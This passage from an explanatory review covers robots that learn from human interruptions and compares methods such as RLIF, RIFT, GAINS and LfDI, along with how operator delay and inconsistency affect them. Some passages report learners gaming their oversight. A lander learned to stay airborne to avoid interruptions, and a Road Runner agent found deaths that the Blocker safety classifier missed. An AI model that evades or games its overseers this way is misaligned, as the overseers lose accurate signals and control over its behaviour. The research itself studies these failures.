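Luo and colleagues then replaced the simulated expert with a person. A robot arm started with five mediocre demonstrations and had to learn to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. The operator watched and took over by touching a 3D mouse whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm succeeded every time. On the cloth-unfolding task, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

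Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the true failure rate on the peg task could be as high as about 14%. The experiment shows that a person's ordinary timing can be good enough for RLIF on tasks where a run lasts at most five seconds and failure is easy to see. The researchers didn't compare operators with different interruption rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the arm would have done with an impatient operator.

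### Later methods

Later research has found cases where the RLIF reward is not enough, such as the lander that learned to stay in the air. The next section explains why a robot can satisfy an interruption rule perfectly and still fail at its task.

Other work tries to reduce the operator's workload. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF and its successors still generally rely on a person to monitor the robot, time the interventions and make the corrections. The paper's method gives these tasks to a second learning program, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, while the human remains as a backup.

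If such a program supplies the interruptions, the reward reflects the program's criteria for interrupting. Some earlier automatic systems ask for help when the robot enters an unfamiliar situation, which is sensible for collecting demonstrations. But if each request also gave the robot a reward of −1, it would learn to avoid anything new, including better ways of doing the job. RLIF assumes that interruptions follow bad actions. That is plausible when an attentive person is interrupting, but a designer who automates the timing has to check it again.

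### Interruption counts as a score

Kendall's car and the LaND robot learned to avoid takeovers, and the researchers then graded both by how far they travelled between takeovers. Luo and colleagues graded their robots on the task itself, for instance by whether the peg was in the hole. Unlike an interruption count, that kind of grade doesn't depend on the operator's patience.

Suppose a robot makes 10 serious errors and 40 minor ones in every 1,000 km. A strict operator who interrupts 90% of the serious errors and 50% of the minor ones interrupts 29 times. If the operator relaxes and interrupts only 10% of the minor errors, the count drops to 13, although the robot drives as before. The count would also drop to 13 if the operator stayed strict and the robot cut its minor errors from 40 to 8. Someone who sees only the two totals can't tell whether the operator or the robot changed.

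For years, the best-known counts of this sort were California's disengagement reports. The requirement dated from 2014, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The last annual release under the old rule covered more than 9 million miles driven in the year to November 2025. The department warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out cars with deployment permits, so a company could lower its count by moving its best-performing cars from testing into commercial service.

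The regulations approved in April 2026 replaced these with monthly reports on takeovers in response to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Test drivers still have to watch the road and be ready to take over. For driverless cars, companies report the times when a vehicle becomes immobilised. The California DMV gave companies 120 days after the regulations took effect to set up the new reports. The department made the change after many comments from the industry. The industry had an obvious interest in the change, but its argument was good, because the old reports made companies look worse if they told their drivers to be careful.

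The new count still depends partly on the operator's caution. If a driver doesn't react to a failure, there is no takeover to report, and somebody has to decide whether each takeover was a response to a failure or a precaution. Companies also have to report hard braking in autonomous mode, which the regulations define as a deceleration of more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. This definition doesn't depend on the driver's opinion, but a nervous driver who takes over early prevents some of the braking that the car would have done by itself, which makes the car look smoother.

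A learning robot can lower the count in a third way, by finding errors that the overseer doesn't notice. Something similar happened in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment let the program repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. But after 16 million frames, the program found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker failed to detect. Deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight, and a count of blocked actions would not have included any of them. Saunders and colleagues noticed because they were also counting deaths, and they found the trick by watching videos of the game. They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and deaths fell by a factor of 20.

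## How much an interruption rule tells the robot about its task

A robot that learns to avoid interruptions learns which behaviours its operator won't accept. If only one acceptable behaviour remains, avoiding interruptions amounts to doing the job. Usually many remain, and some are useless. Pronovost and colleagues found a way to describe the behaviours an interruption rule allows, and a way for the robot to choose among them.

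### Behaviour as a set of frequencies

They describe a policy by its *visitation frequencies*, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × (P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

P₍t₎ is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that turns left once and then drives straight forever has a frequency of 0.1 for turning left and 0.9 for driving straight.

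With these frequencies as weights, the average reward is the sum of d(s,a) × r(s,a) over all states and actions, and the interruption rate is the sum of d(s,a) × φ(s,a).

In a small invented example, a lander near the ground makes a single decision, which is whether to land softly, drop fast or hover. Its policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The top corner represents dropping, the bottom left landing and the bottom right hovering. A policy that always takes the same action is at a corner, and one that lands half of the time and hovers the other half is at the middle of the bottom edge.

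Suppose the operator stops every fast drop and nothing else. The interruption rate then equals the probability of dropping, which is the point's height above the bottom edge. Every policy on that edge, from always landing to always hovering, therefore has the lowest possible rate, zero. If the operator also stops half of the hovering landers, the rate rises from left to right along the edge, and only the landing corner stays at zero.

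A real task has more states and actions, so the shape has more dimensions, but as long as the numbers of states and actions are finite, it is still a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. It has no dents, because a robot that flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies gets frequencies halfway between theirs. Since the interruption rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate form a *face* of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

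An action can fall outside this face even if the operator never stops the robot for taking it. For example, a lander might tilt so far when close to the ground that it will drop fast no matter what it does next. The tilt itself has φ = 0, but no policy that includes it can avoid interruption.

### From one behaviour to thousands

At one extreme, an operator interrupts the robot whenever it departs from the best action. If each state has a single best action, only one set of frequencies has an interruption rate of zero, so a robot that avoids all interruptions has learned the task completely. This operator has to know the best action in every state and watch every step.

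At the other extreme, an operator forbids one bad action in one state. In a task with ten states and three actions in each, a robot can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed policies. Forbidding a single action leaves at least 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 of them, and almost any of these may be bad at the task.

Pronovost and colleagues measure *informativeness* by the largest difference in average true reward between any two least-interrupted policies, because counting these policies doesn't show how much they differ in quality. A smaller gap means a more informative rule. If landing softly is worth 1, hovering 0 and dropping −1, the gap is 1 when the operator stops only drops, and 0 when the operator also stops half of the hovering landers. Calculating the gap requires the true reward, which the robot in their setting doesn't have, so the measure is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

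The gap also doesn't show whether any of the least-interrupted behaviours does the job well. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the gap is at most ε, every least-interrupted behaviour comes within ε of the best behaviour in that group, but even that one may be bad. In the two-operator example, operator E interrupted only errors, so standing still was the one behaviour with the lowest interruption rate. The gap is therefore zero, yet the robot never does its job.

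### The lander that stayed in the air

The simulated lunar lander is an example of a large gap. The operator stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which penalizes interruptions and uses no other reward, produced landers that avoided interruptions by staying away from the ground. How they did this differed noticeably between training runs, as one would expect if many behaviours satisfy the rule equally well.

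Pronovost and colleagues then trained a lander with their own method, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT). It also avoided interruptions, but it landed.

Both methods started from the same kind of prior policy, which the researchers made by having a network copy demonstrations. RLIF uses that policy only as a starting point and can drift away from it at no cost. RIFT charges the robot for drifting throughout training. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of

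γᵗ × [−φ(s₍t₎,a₍t₎) − ω × KL(π, π₀)]

where π₀ is the prior policy and ω sets how much staying close to it matters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In each state it is the sum over all actions of

π(a|s) × log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s))

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the robot favours actions that the prior policy would rarely take.

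### Why the prior policy acts as a reward

In the triangle, the effect is easy to calculate. Say the prior policy lands softly with a probability of 0.5, drops with 0.4 and hovers with 0.1, and the operator stops only drops. For a single decision, the best policy under RIFT's objective multiplies each of the prior's probabilities by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales them to add up to 1. With ω = 0.2, the probability of dropping falls from 40% to about 0.5%. As ω approaches zero it vanishes, and the other two become

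landing: 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83%

hovering: 0.1/0.6 ≈ 17%

The prior policy was five times as likely to land as to hover, and RIFT preserves that ratio. Without a prior policy, a learner that chooses among the permitted actions with equal probability would land half of the time.

When the robot makes many decisions in a row, it also has to consider where each action leads. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if some policy is never interrupted, then as ω shrinks towards zero the result is the same as removing every action that leads to an interruption and then training the robot on the remaining actions. The reward in that training is log π₀(a|s), plus a bonus for varied choices. An action that the prior policy takes half of the time gets a reward of log 0.5 ≈ −0.7, and one that it takes one time in a hundred gets −4.6. For RLIF, the corresponding reward is zero for every permitted action, so only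 the bonus for variety remains.

The operator removes behaviours, and the prior policy ranks the rest. This makes sense if the prior policy came from demonstrations, because someone who demonstrates a landing shows that the goal is to land, which an operator who stops fast descents does not show.

RIFT's ideal solution is also guaranteed to be interrupted no more often than the prior policy, and less often unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible rate. The robot incurs no drift penalty if it keeps the prior policy, so it drifts only if that reduces interruptions. RLIF has no such guarantee, since a large bonus for variety can cause more interruptions than the robot started with. RIFT's guarantee covers only the interruption rate, not how well the robot does the task.

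The paper's result about task reward is much weaker. If log π₀ is within ε of the true reward for every permitted action, the robot's average reward is at most 2ε + log n below that of the best permitted policy, where n is the number of actions. With the triangle's three actions, log n is about 1.1, but the permitted behaviours differ by at most 1, so the bound rules out none of them. Another result shows that a strong general guarantee is impossible because, whenever at least two sets of frequencies remain, any method of picking one will pick a worse one than another under some true reward.

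### Putting the method into practice

RIFT can do this calculation without knowing the true reward. It builds on Residual Q-Learning, a method for adjusting a policy towards an extra reward when the reward behind the original policy is unknown. RIFT needs only the prior policy's action probabilities and a record of which steps led to an interruption. Because the method is off-policy, it can keep learning from old interruptions, which matters when each one takes a person's time.

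Pronovost and colleagues had to replace the prior policy's exact probabilities, which made training unstable, with a bell curve centred on its preferred action. In the lander, this amounts to a penalty per step of

0.2 × (distance from the prior policy's preferred action)²

while an interruption costs 1. Engine settings run from −1 to 1, so a robot that sets one engine 0.5 away from the prior policy's choice pays 0.05 for each step. After about twenty such steps, it has paid as much as for an interruption. A brief correction to the prior policy is therefore cheap, but a habit that takes a long detour to avoid may survive even though the operator keeps interrupting it.

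The designers can lower ω to reduce the penalty for detours. In theory the solution should barely change once ω is small, but a very small ω makes the difference between permitted behaviours hard to estimate without a lot of data. In the experiments, RIFT performed close to its best across a ten- to hundredfold range of ω. The best value was lower when the interruptions were more informative, because the robot then needed the prior policy less.

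### Thresholds, delays and mistakes

The researchers varied how informative the rule was by changing the threshold B of the Q-value gap rule in the lander and two other simulated machines, a runner called Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker. RLIF did well when B was small and the operator tolerated little, and worse as the operator became more tolerant. RIFT outperformed RLIF across the three tasks, with the largest difference when the operator was tolerant and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts. In Half Cheetah, the RLIF robot bounced up and down as it moved slowly forward, while the RIFT robot ran faster and wasted less movement.

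They then made the lander's operator late or unreliable. The table gives the percentage of successful landings once training was over and nobody was interrupting:

| Operator | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the gap rule exactly | 62–66 | 99 |
| Stops the lander 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops the lander 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45 | 99 |
| Misses 99% of them | 20 | 95 |
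| Has a 90% chance of wrongly stopping a good run | 67 | 91 |
| Has a 98% chance | 43 | 78 |
| Has a 99% chance | 59 | 61 |

Many of the figures for RLIF have margins of 20 percentage points or more either way, so chance could partly explain its drop from about 62% to 27% with a short delay, but not its drop to 1%. RIFT's success rates varied little between runs except under the heaviest noise.

Missed stops and wrong stops harm learning in different ways. If the operator misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop, the average penalty for such a step shrinks from 1 to 0.1, but it still applies to the actions that deserve it. A wrong stop ends a good run, so the learner doesn't see what would have followed. With a 99% chance of a wrong stop, only about one good run in a hundred reaches the landing. According to the paper, RIFT keeps a statistically significant lead even under extreme noise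 of this kind, but at 99% the two methods perform almost equally.

A small error rate per step is enough to produce a 90% chance of a wrong stop. If a landing lasts 250 steps, an operator with a 0.9% chance of wrongly pressing the button at each step will stop about 90% of good runs.

### What the prior policy contributes

A prior policy can succeed often and still be of little use to RIFT. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander from scratch using only the penalty for interruptions, then used the result as the prior policy. It landed successfully nearly half of the time, but RIFT barely changed that figure. Because the prior policy was trained only on the interruption rule, it added no information for choosing among the behaviours the rule permitted. A prior policy copied from demonstrations may crash more often but still be a better guide, as long as its choices reflect the purpose of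 the task.

The prior policy also may not rule out a failure that the operator overlooks. In some tests, the operator stopped the lander only for reasons related to its horizontal movement. RIFT's remaining failures under these rules were crashes into the ground. The operator never interrupted for a hard landing itself, and staying close to the prior policy wasn't enough to prevent one.

In other cases, RIFT learned behaviour that its prior policy lacked. With an overcautious operator, who objected even to the descent speed of the well-trained reference policy, the RIFT lander learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the reference or the prior policy. When its first landing attempt failed, it sometimes circled round to try again, which neither of them had done. The least-interrupted behaviours no longer included the reference policy's way of landing, but they did include other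 ways of landing.

The conditions in most of these experiments favoured RIFT, because the prior policies came from demonstrations by an optimal policy and, in the threshold tests, the simulated operator judged the robot by the same policy. In a factory, the person who demonstrates a task and the person who later supervises the robot may have different standards, and RIFT would then have to combine a prior policy with conflicting interruptions.

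The simulated operators also supervised for a very long time. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person about 69 hours to supervise on a real robot making ten decisions per second. The researchers chose simulation because it is hard to control a human operator's interruption rule precisely, and they leave tests with people to future work.

### The same learner under different rules

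Methods that copy the operator's corrections are also sensitive to the interruption rule. Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of corrections, each from an operator who let a different amount of error build up before stepping in. The humanoid scored 4,165 with the operator who stepped in soonest, 3,714 with the average one and 3,343 with the slowest. Since the amount of correction was the same, the difference must come from when the operators gave it.

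Which learning method looks best can depend on the interruption rule. When Teegavarapu and colleagues switched their simulated operators from random interruptions to a Q-value gap rule, the change favoured HG-DAgger, while HIL, a method that adds the operator's corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning, did worse. A company that chose its method by testing with one kind of simulated operator could therefore choose the wrong one for its staff.

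When four people supervised two of the tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed, perhaps because people's interruptions are less informative than those of the simulated experts RLIF was designed around. But the limit was only 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, and HIL also failed, even though it had a programmed reward for success. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

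### Human operators with different standards

No published experiment appears to have compared the behaviour of copies of the same robot trained by human operators with different standards, though several studies came close.

In the user study for *MILE*, ten people each intervened on the same starting policy for a robot arm that had to put a block through a hole. The study reports how well a model predicted their interruptions and how they rated the retrained robots, but not how the robots differed. Teegavarapu and colleagues saved the 24 final policies from their human study, one per person per task, but didn't test whether the people who stepped in most readily ended up with different robots. Someone with access to the records could still test this.

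Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, adapted the same cruise control to 43 drivers in a simulator. The system chose its speed from map data, and drivers could override it with the pedals. After each drive, an algorithm adjusted the planned speed wherever the driver had intervened, moving it about halfway towards the driver's chosen speed. Drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive version and intervened less often. However, the study was designed to compare the adaptive system with the original, not to compare different drivers' versions. A driver who presses the accelerator also shows roughly what speed would be better, which an emergency stop doesn't.

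The closest match is *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), which simulated a robot carrying an object through one of two gaps in a wall. Several scripted users took turns supervising it, and they disagreed about which gap it should use, where it should put the object down and how fast it should go. When the robot broke the supervising user's own standard, that user took over and finished the run their way. Scripting the users made it possible to rerun the whole history without one of them, which is impossible with people.

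One user's preferences could make a large difference to the robot's behavior. Even when all the other users preferred the opposite gap, the robot used this user's gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot that had never interacted with the user. In a second task, with a simulated arm, the same user wanted objects put down outside the goal area, and the robot succeeded in 33% of runs with this user and 60% without.

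The users' standards also interacted. When one user was present, the others interrupted for somewhat different reasons than they did in the rerun without that user. Their own standards had not changed, but the first user had already altered the robot they were supervising. However, all of these users showed the robot what to do, and it copied them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of when they interrupted from the effect of what they then demonstrated.

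To test the interruption rule alone, a study would need operators who can only stop the robot, with some told to allow it, for example, 20 seconds and others 40. It would also need many training runs. When Pathak and Krishna removed a single user, the overall change in the robot's actions was only 1 to 1.75 times the change they got by repeating the same training with different random numbers. A study with only a few operators might therefore miss a real effect unless it looked for particular habits, such as which gap the robot prefers.

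## Late and inconsistent interruptions

RLIF places its penalty on the step just before an interruption, but by then the fault may be over. Suppose a sidewalk robot that makes ten decisions per second lets a wheel drop over the kerb. One second later, it has climbed back and is driving down the middle of the sidewalk. The monitor saw the wheel drop but only reaches the switch 1.5 seconds after it happened, so the penalty lands on the step at 1.4 seconds, when the robot was driving well.

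A learning algorithm can pass a penalty back to earlier steps, but only through the states in between. If the robot's state is just its position and camera image, the middle of the sidewalk looks the same after a kerb strike as at any other time. Suppose late interruptions, each with a reward of −1, come once every 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving down the middle then has a value of about −0.001/(1 − 0.99) = −0.1. Going over the kerb takes ten steps without a penalty and leads back to the middle, so its value is 0.99¹⁰ × (−0.1) ≈ −0.09, and the robot learns that clipping the kerb is slightly better than driving properly.

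Delay does less harm when the fault's effects are still visible at the time of the interruption. If the robot had still been in the gutter when the monitor acted, it would have been penalized for being there and would have learned to stay out. A good prior policy also helps, which is why, in tests by Pronovost and colleagues, RIFT still landed reliably when long delays ruined RLIF's performance.

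### How late people are

In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons measured how quickly people pushed a robot arm to correct its errors. The arm put a peg into a hole, poured foam balls into a basket, and drew and erased a square. The researchers had scripted the errors, such as pouring too early or hitting an obstacle, so they knew when each one began. Eight participants saw the correct version of each task once and then faced every error eight times in random order. They typically pushed the arm two to four seconds after an error began, and tended to react sooner to safety errors than to task failures.

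These figures include more than reaction time, because the researchers counted from the moment the arm left its correct path, and a person may need a while to notice the error. Participants also corrected runs that contained no error, first touching the arm about three seconds after the start. Pang and colleagues suggest that the participants had come to expect errors. If so, some of the pushes that followed a real error may not have been responses to it.

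In a larger study, 120 people supervised an arm that fitted blocks into coloured holes but sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly to one side. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed the 3,585 runs that people corrected. Many of the corrections came near the end of the movement, and early ones were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately. It is hard to tell which hole an arm is heading for until it gets close, so late corrections don't necessarily mean that people were slow.

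Late corrections were also less useful. The researchers tried to use where a person grasped the arm, how they first pushed it and when they stepped in to predict where they wanted to move it. Including the timing improved the predictions when the researchers excluded corrections from the last tenth of the movement, but made them worse when those corrections were included.

### The same video, five times

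Operators are not late by a consistent amount, so designers can't fully correct for the delay by moving the penalty back a fixed number of steps. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interruptions varied by over 10 frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For one operator, 39% varied by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

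The measurement used only two operators, and from the second viewing on they could remember what was coming. It also doesn't capture lateness, since an operator who was always exactly two seconds late would appear perfectly consistent.

The learning method in the paper, also called GAINS, gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before an interruption. If operators interrupt the same action only some of the time, the action's return varies. An ordinary Q-value is only the average of these returns. GAINS estimates their whole distribution as a list of values from worst to best. To choose an action during training, it samples several candidate actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each one's distribution, and takes the action with the highest average.

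Suppose a quick grasp returns 10 on 80% of attempts and −1 on the other 20%, while a slower grasp always returns 7. The quick grasp has the better average, 7.8. But the worse half of its outcomes averages

(0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 5.6

so GAINS picks the slower grasp. In the experiments it averaged the lower 50% or 70% of the distribution, depending on the task. When the researchers raised this to 90%, the large reward for success drowned out the penalties and the robot learned less well. At 10%, it was so cautious that it learned slowly.

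This makes the robot wary of actions that sometimes lead to an interruption, but it doesn't identify the step at fault, because the penalty still applies to the last step. The robot also can't distinguish the risky grasp from a sound action that a nervous operator stops one time in five.

Overall, GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. Its largest lead over RLIF was on a long simulated task of pushing three boxes to their targets, where it reached 94%. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB stick, it passed 90% within an hour. RLIF did badly with the USB stick, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that operators stepped in late because they couldn't see the plug well.

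The version of RLIF in these comparisons also received the reward for success and the safety penalty. In a cabinet-opening test, the original version, which learns only from interruptions, kept up for about 3,000 steps and then quickly got worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that it was learning to avoid interruptions without guidance towards the goal, much like the lander that stayed in the air.

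It is unclear how much of GAINS's lead comes from coping with inconsistent operators. On the box task, success fell by 13.4% when the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions. It fell by 30.7% when they reset a training threshold that has nothing to do with human timing but helps the network learn from the rare reward of 10. They also didn't vary how inconsistent the operators were, so the experiments don't show whether GAINS helps more when timing is worse.

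### Penalising a stretch of steps

*Res-HIL* spreads the penalty over the last three steps before an interruption. The step that is i steps before the last one loses

0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

which gives 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. The robot makes seven decisions per second, so the penalty covers about 0.4 seconds. The delays that Pang and colleagues measured would amount to 14 to 28 steps, so the penalty would often reach the start of a fault only through the values of later states. The decay also assumes that the steps closest to the interruption are the likeliest culprits. With an operator who is always late, they are the likeliest to be innocent.

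The method penalises only the first two interruptions in a run, because the penalties for many interruptions could otherwise outweigh the reward for finishing. Success earns 10 and failure loses 2. If the penalty for the last step were 1, as in RLIF, each interruption would subtract 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96. A successful run with seven interruptions would then earn 10 − 13.7 = −3.7, which is worse than the −2 for failing at once. With the cap, the same run earns about 6.1. At the paper's own setting, the total penalty for seven interruptions is only 0.7, so the cap is more of a safeguard there.

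A drawback of the cap is that mistakes late in a run can go unpenalized. In one task, the robot has to route a cable round an obstacle and then plug it in. If the operator interrupts twice during the routing, no penalty applies to mistakes with the plug in that run. The robot can still learn from those mistakes, because it also copies the operator's corrections.

On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without copying the corrections, it reached only 20%. These tests show that the penalty is useful, but they don't compare the three-step penalty with a one-step or twenty-step penalty.

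A longer window can count harmless steps as bad. Zhu and colleagues tested an older method called EIL, which treats every step in a fixed window before each interruption as bad, on driving tasks with windows of 5 and 30 steps. The 30-step window worked poorly, apparently because many of the steps in it were harmless. Treating everything outside the window as good can also go wrong, because when the operator is late, some of the errors fall outside it. Even the best version of EIL crashed or left the road in every run on a simulated highway.

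A robot can instead look for the point where things started to go wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate, from camera images and the arm's position, how much of a task is complete. Their method, PACT, searches the run before a takeover for a point where this estimate drops. It treats the steps from that point as faulty until progress recovers or the person takes over.

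PACT was designed to correct misplaced credit rather than misplaced blame. If a person rescues a run and it then succeeds, ordinary updates carry the reward back through the robot's mistake. In the faulty stretch, PACT therefore lowers the target for the learning update by

w × [Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action)]

where both Q-values are for the moment of takeover. If the difference is negative, PACT makes no change. The weight w rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end, so late steps still take most of the blame.

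Across five real tasks, average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. Part of the improvement comes from a second change, which pulls the policy directly towards the person's corrections. On the one task where Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately, success after 30 minutes was 90% with both changes, 60% without the lowered targets and 80% without the pull. The adjustment is rough. Estimates for faulty stretches went from 0.02 to 0.11 too high to 0.04 to 0.15 too low, and the error grew on four of the five tasks.

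Q-OIL's bonus for corrections can also misplace credit. When Teegavarapu and colleagues let the bonus spread to earlier steps in a small grid world, the learner overvalued the places where it had been failing and got stuck.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for operators who step in once errors have added up past a tolerance α. LfDI compares whole stretches of behaviour and works out which contained more error, without trying to identify when the fault occurred.

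Suppose an operator interrupted one stretch at a tolerance of 3 and let another pass at a tolerance of 2. The first contained more than 3 units of error and the second at most 2, so the first was worse. If the operator had interrupted the first at a tolerance of 1 and let the second pass at a tolerance of 3, we couldn't tell which was worse, because the second may contain more error. LfDI therefore uses a pair only if the tolerance for the interrupted stretch was at least as high as the tolerance for the one that passed. The two stretches can come from different runs.

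From these pairs, a network learns a cost for every action in every state. If the costs in two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

With C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 1, this is 73%. Training adjusts the costs until the predictions fit the pairs. Suppose an interrupted stretch contains both ordinary cruising and a sudden swerve. Cruising also fills the stretches that the operator let pass, so raising its cost would raise theirs too. The network therefore has to assign the high cost to the swerve, wherever it occurred in the stretch.

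The comparisons alone did not determine the costs well enough, so Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the expert's actions and trained the network to predict the size of each error. Without this step, 99% of highway runs ended in a crash or off the road. The robot's policy then learns to copy the expert's corrections and to keep the estimated cost low everywhere else.

Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, learned from the same interruptions:

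| Task | Measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance travelled | 928 | 510 |
| | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 34% | 85% |
| Roundabout | Runs completed | 72% | 61% |
| | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 24% | 36% |
| Intersection | Runs completed | 51% | 52% |
| | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 40% | 45% |

LfDI had more information, because the experts rated how bad things had become at each interruption and the method also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without the extra runs, its highway failure rate rose from 34% to 50%. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the tolerance they had asked the experts to aim for, the rate rose to 58%. Both rates are still well below HG-DAgger's.

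In the humanoid simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI only on the slowest operator's data. It scored 3,863, recovering about three fifths of what HG-DAgger had lost because of the delay. But a method that learned from separately collected preferences scored 3,739, a difference well within the variation between results.

### Patient or slow?

Suppose a robot arm hesitates before inserting a peg, and two operators both stop it after three seconds. One wanted it to move on after half a second but was looking elsewhere, while the other was happy to give it three seconds. Both kinds of delay occur in practice. One participant in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues waited on purpose, while some of the experts who worked with Zhu and colleagues failed to react in time. If the two operators' logs are identical, a method that learns only from the logs will train the same robot for both,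 and that robot can suit only one of them.

RLIF suits the patient operator, as long as the robot can tell how long it has been hesitating. The robot then learns that hesitating brings no penalty until just before the three seconds are up. GAINS works from camera images and readings of the robot's own position, in which the first second of hesitation may look just like the third. The patient operator would then appear inconsistent, because only some of the steps that look the same lead to a penalty. GAINS is cautious, so it would steer the robot away from hesitating at all, which is what the slow operator wanted.

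With the method in *Res-HIL*, the designers have to choose how far back the penalty reaches. If they extend it over the three seconds before an interruption, they correct for the slow operator's delay but also penalise behaviour that the patient operator accepts. PACT dates the fault from the first drop in progress, however long the person waited before stepping in, so it treats the patient operator as if they were late. But if an arm only hesitates, its progress doesn't drop, and PACT may not detect a fault.

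In LfDI, the operator rates how bad things had become but doesn't report why they waited, so both operators could give the same rating. The robot then learns to reduce the estimated cost everywhere, including the cost of errors small enough for the patient operator to accept. That does little harm if the errors serve no purpose. But a tunnel robot that learns to avoid looking stuck may stop backing out of dead ends, which is the manoeuvre the patient operator was waiting for.

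In the block-fitting study, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in earlier when the robot appeared more competent, and sometimes made unnecessary corrections. So designers also can't assume, as Zhu and colleagues do, that operators wait longer as a robot improves.

Some situations distinguish a patient operator from a slow one. If the arm starts moving again after two seconds, the patient operator leaves it alone, while the slow one may still stop it at three, when nothing is wrong any more. A patient operator should also react quickly to an imminent collision, which a slow one can't. Participants in the study by Pang and colleagues reacted sooner to safety errors, which suggests that some of them had chosen to wait in other cases, although a collision is also easier to notice than a slightly misplaced peg. An operator with a fixed limit should stop the same video at about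 the same point every time, so the variation of more than three seconds that Zhang and colleagues recorded looks more like indecision or inattention than patience.

Researchers could also ask the operator to watch a recording in the same session and mark the moment when they first wanted the robot to do something else. Zhu and colleagues point out that experts can give their ratings after all the data has been collected. The time from the marked moment to the actual interruption would be delay, and any waiting before that moment would be patience. The operator would have to mark each recording several times because people vary so much, and knowing how the run ended might lead them to place the moment too early.

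## Learning from the takeover and inferring the reason for it

The times when operators stepped in can't show whether they were patient or slow, but most logs contain more than those times. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a rally car that learns under the supervision of an expert driver. When the car skids towards the edge of the track, the driver takes over, steers it back and returns control. The takeover shows that something was wrong with the car's position or its last few actions, and the driver's steering shows one way out of a skid. The driver left the car alone before the skid, so its driving there was presumably acceptable. RLIF builds its reward only from when the driver steps in. Other methods also copy the steering or learn from the driving before the takeover, and some try to work out why the driver stepped in.

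### Copying the takeover

In the original DAgger, an expert gives the right action while the robot may still be in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe, and that people probably give worse answers when the machine doesn't respond to them, because the missing response feels like a lag in the controls. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes the controls. In simulated and real driving, it outperformed both DAgger and plain copying of demonstrations.

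Later methods give corrections extra weight. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, observed that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult stage of a task and return control once the robot is through it. The corrections therefore mark the difficult stages and show how to get past them.

Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built for robots that learn on the job, sorts the steps in its log into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's own steps, and the robot's last 15 steps before each takeover. Those 15 steps cover about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. In training, each step has the weight

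(share its class should have) / (share its class has in the log)

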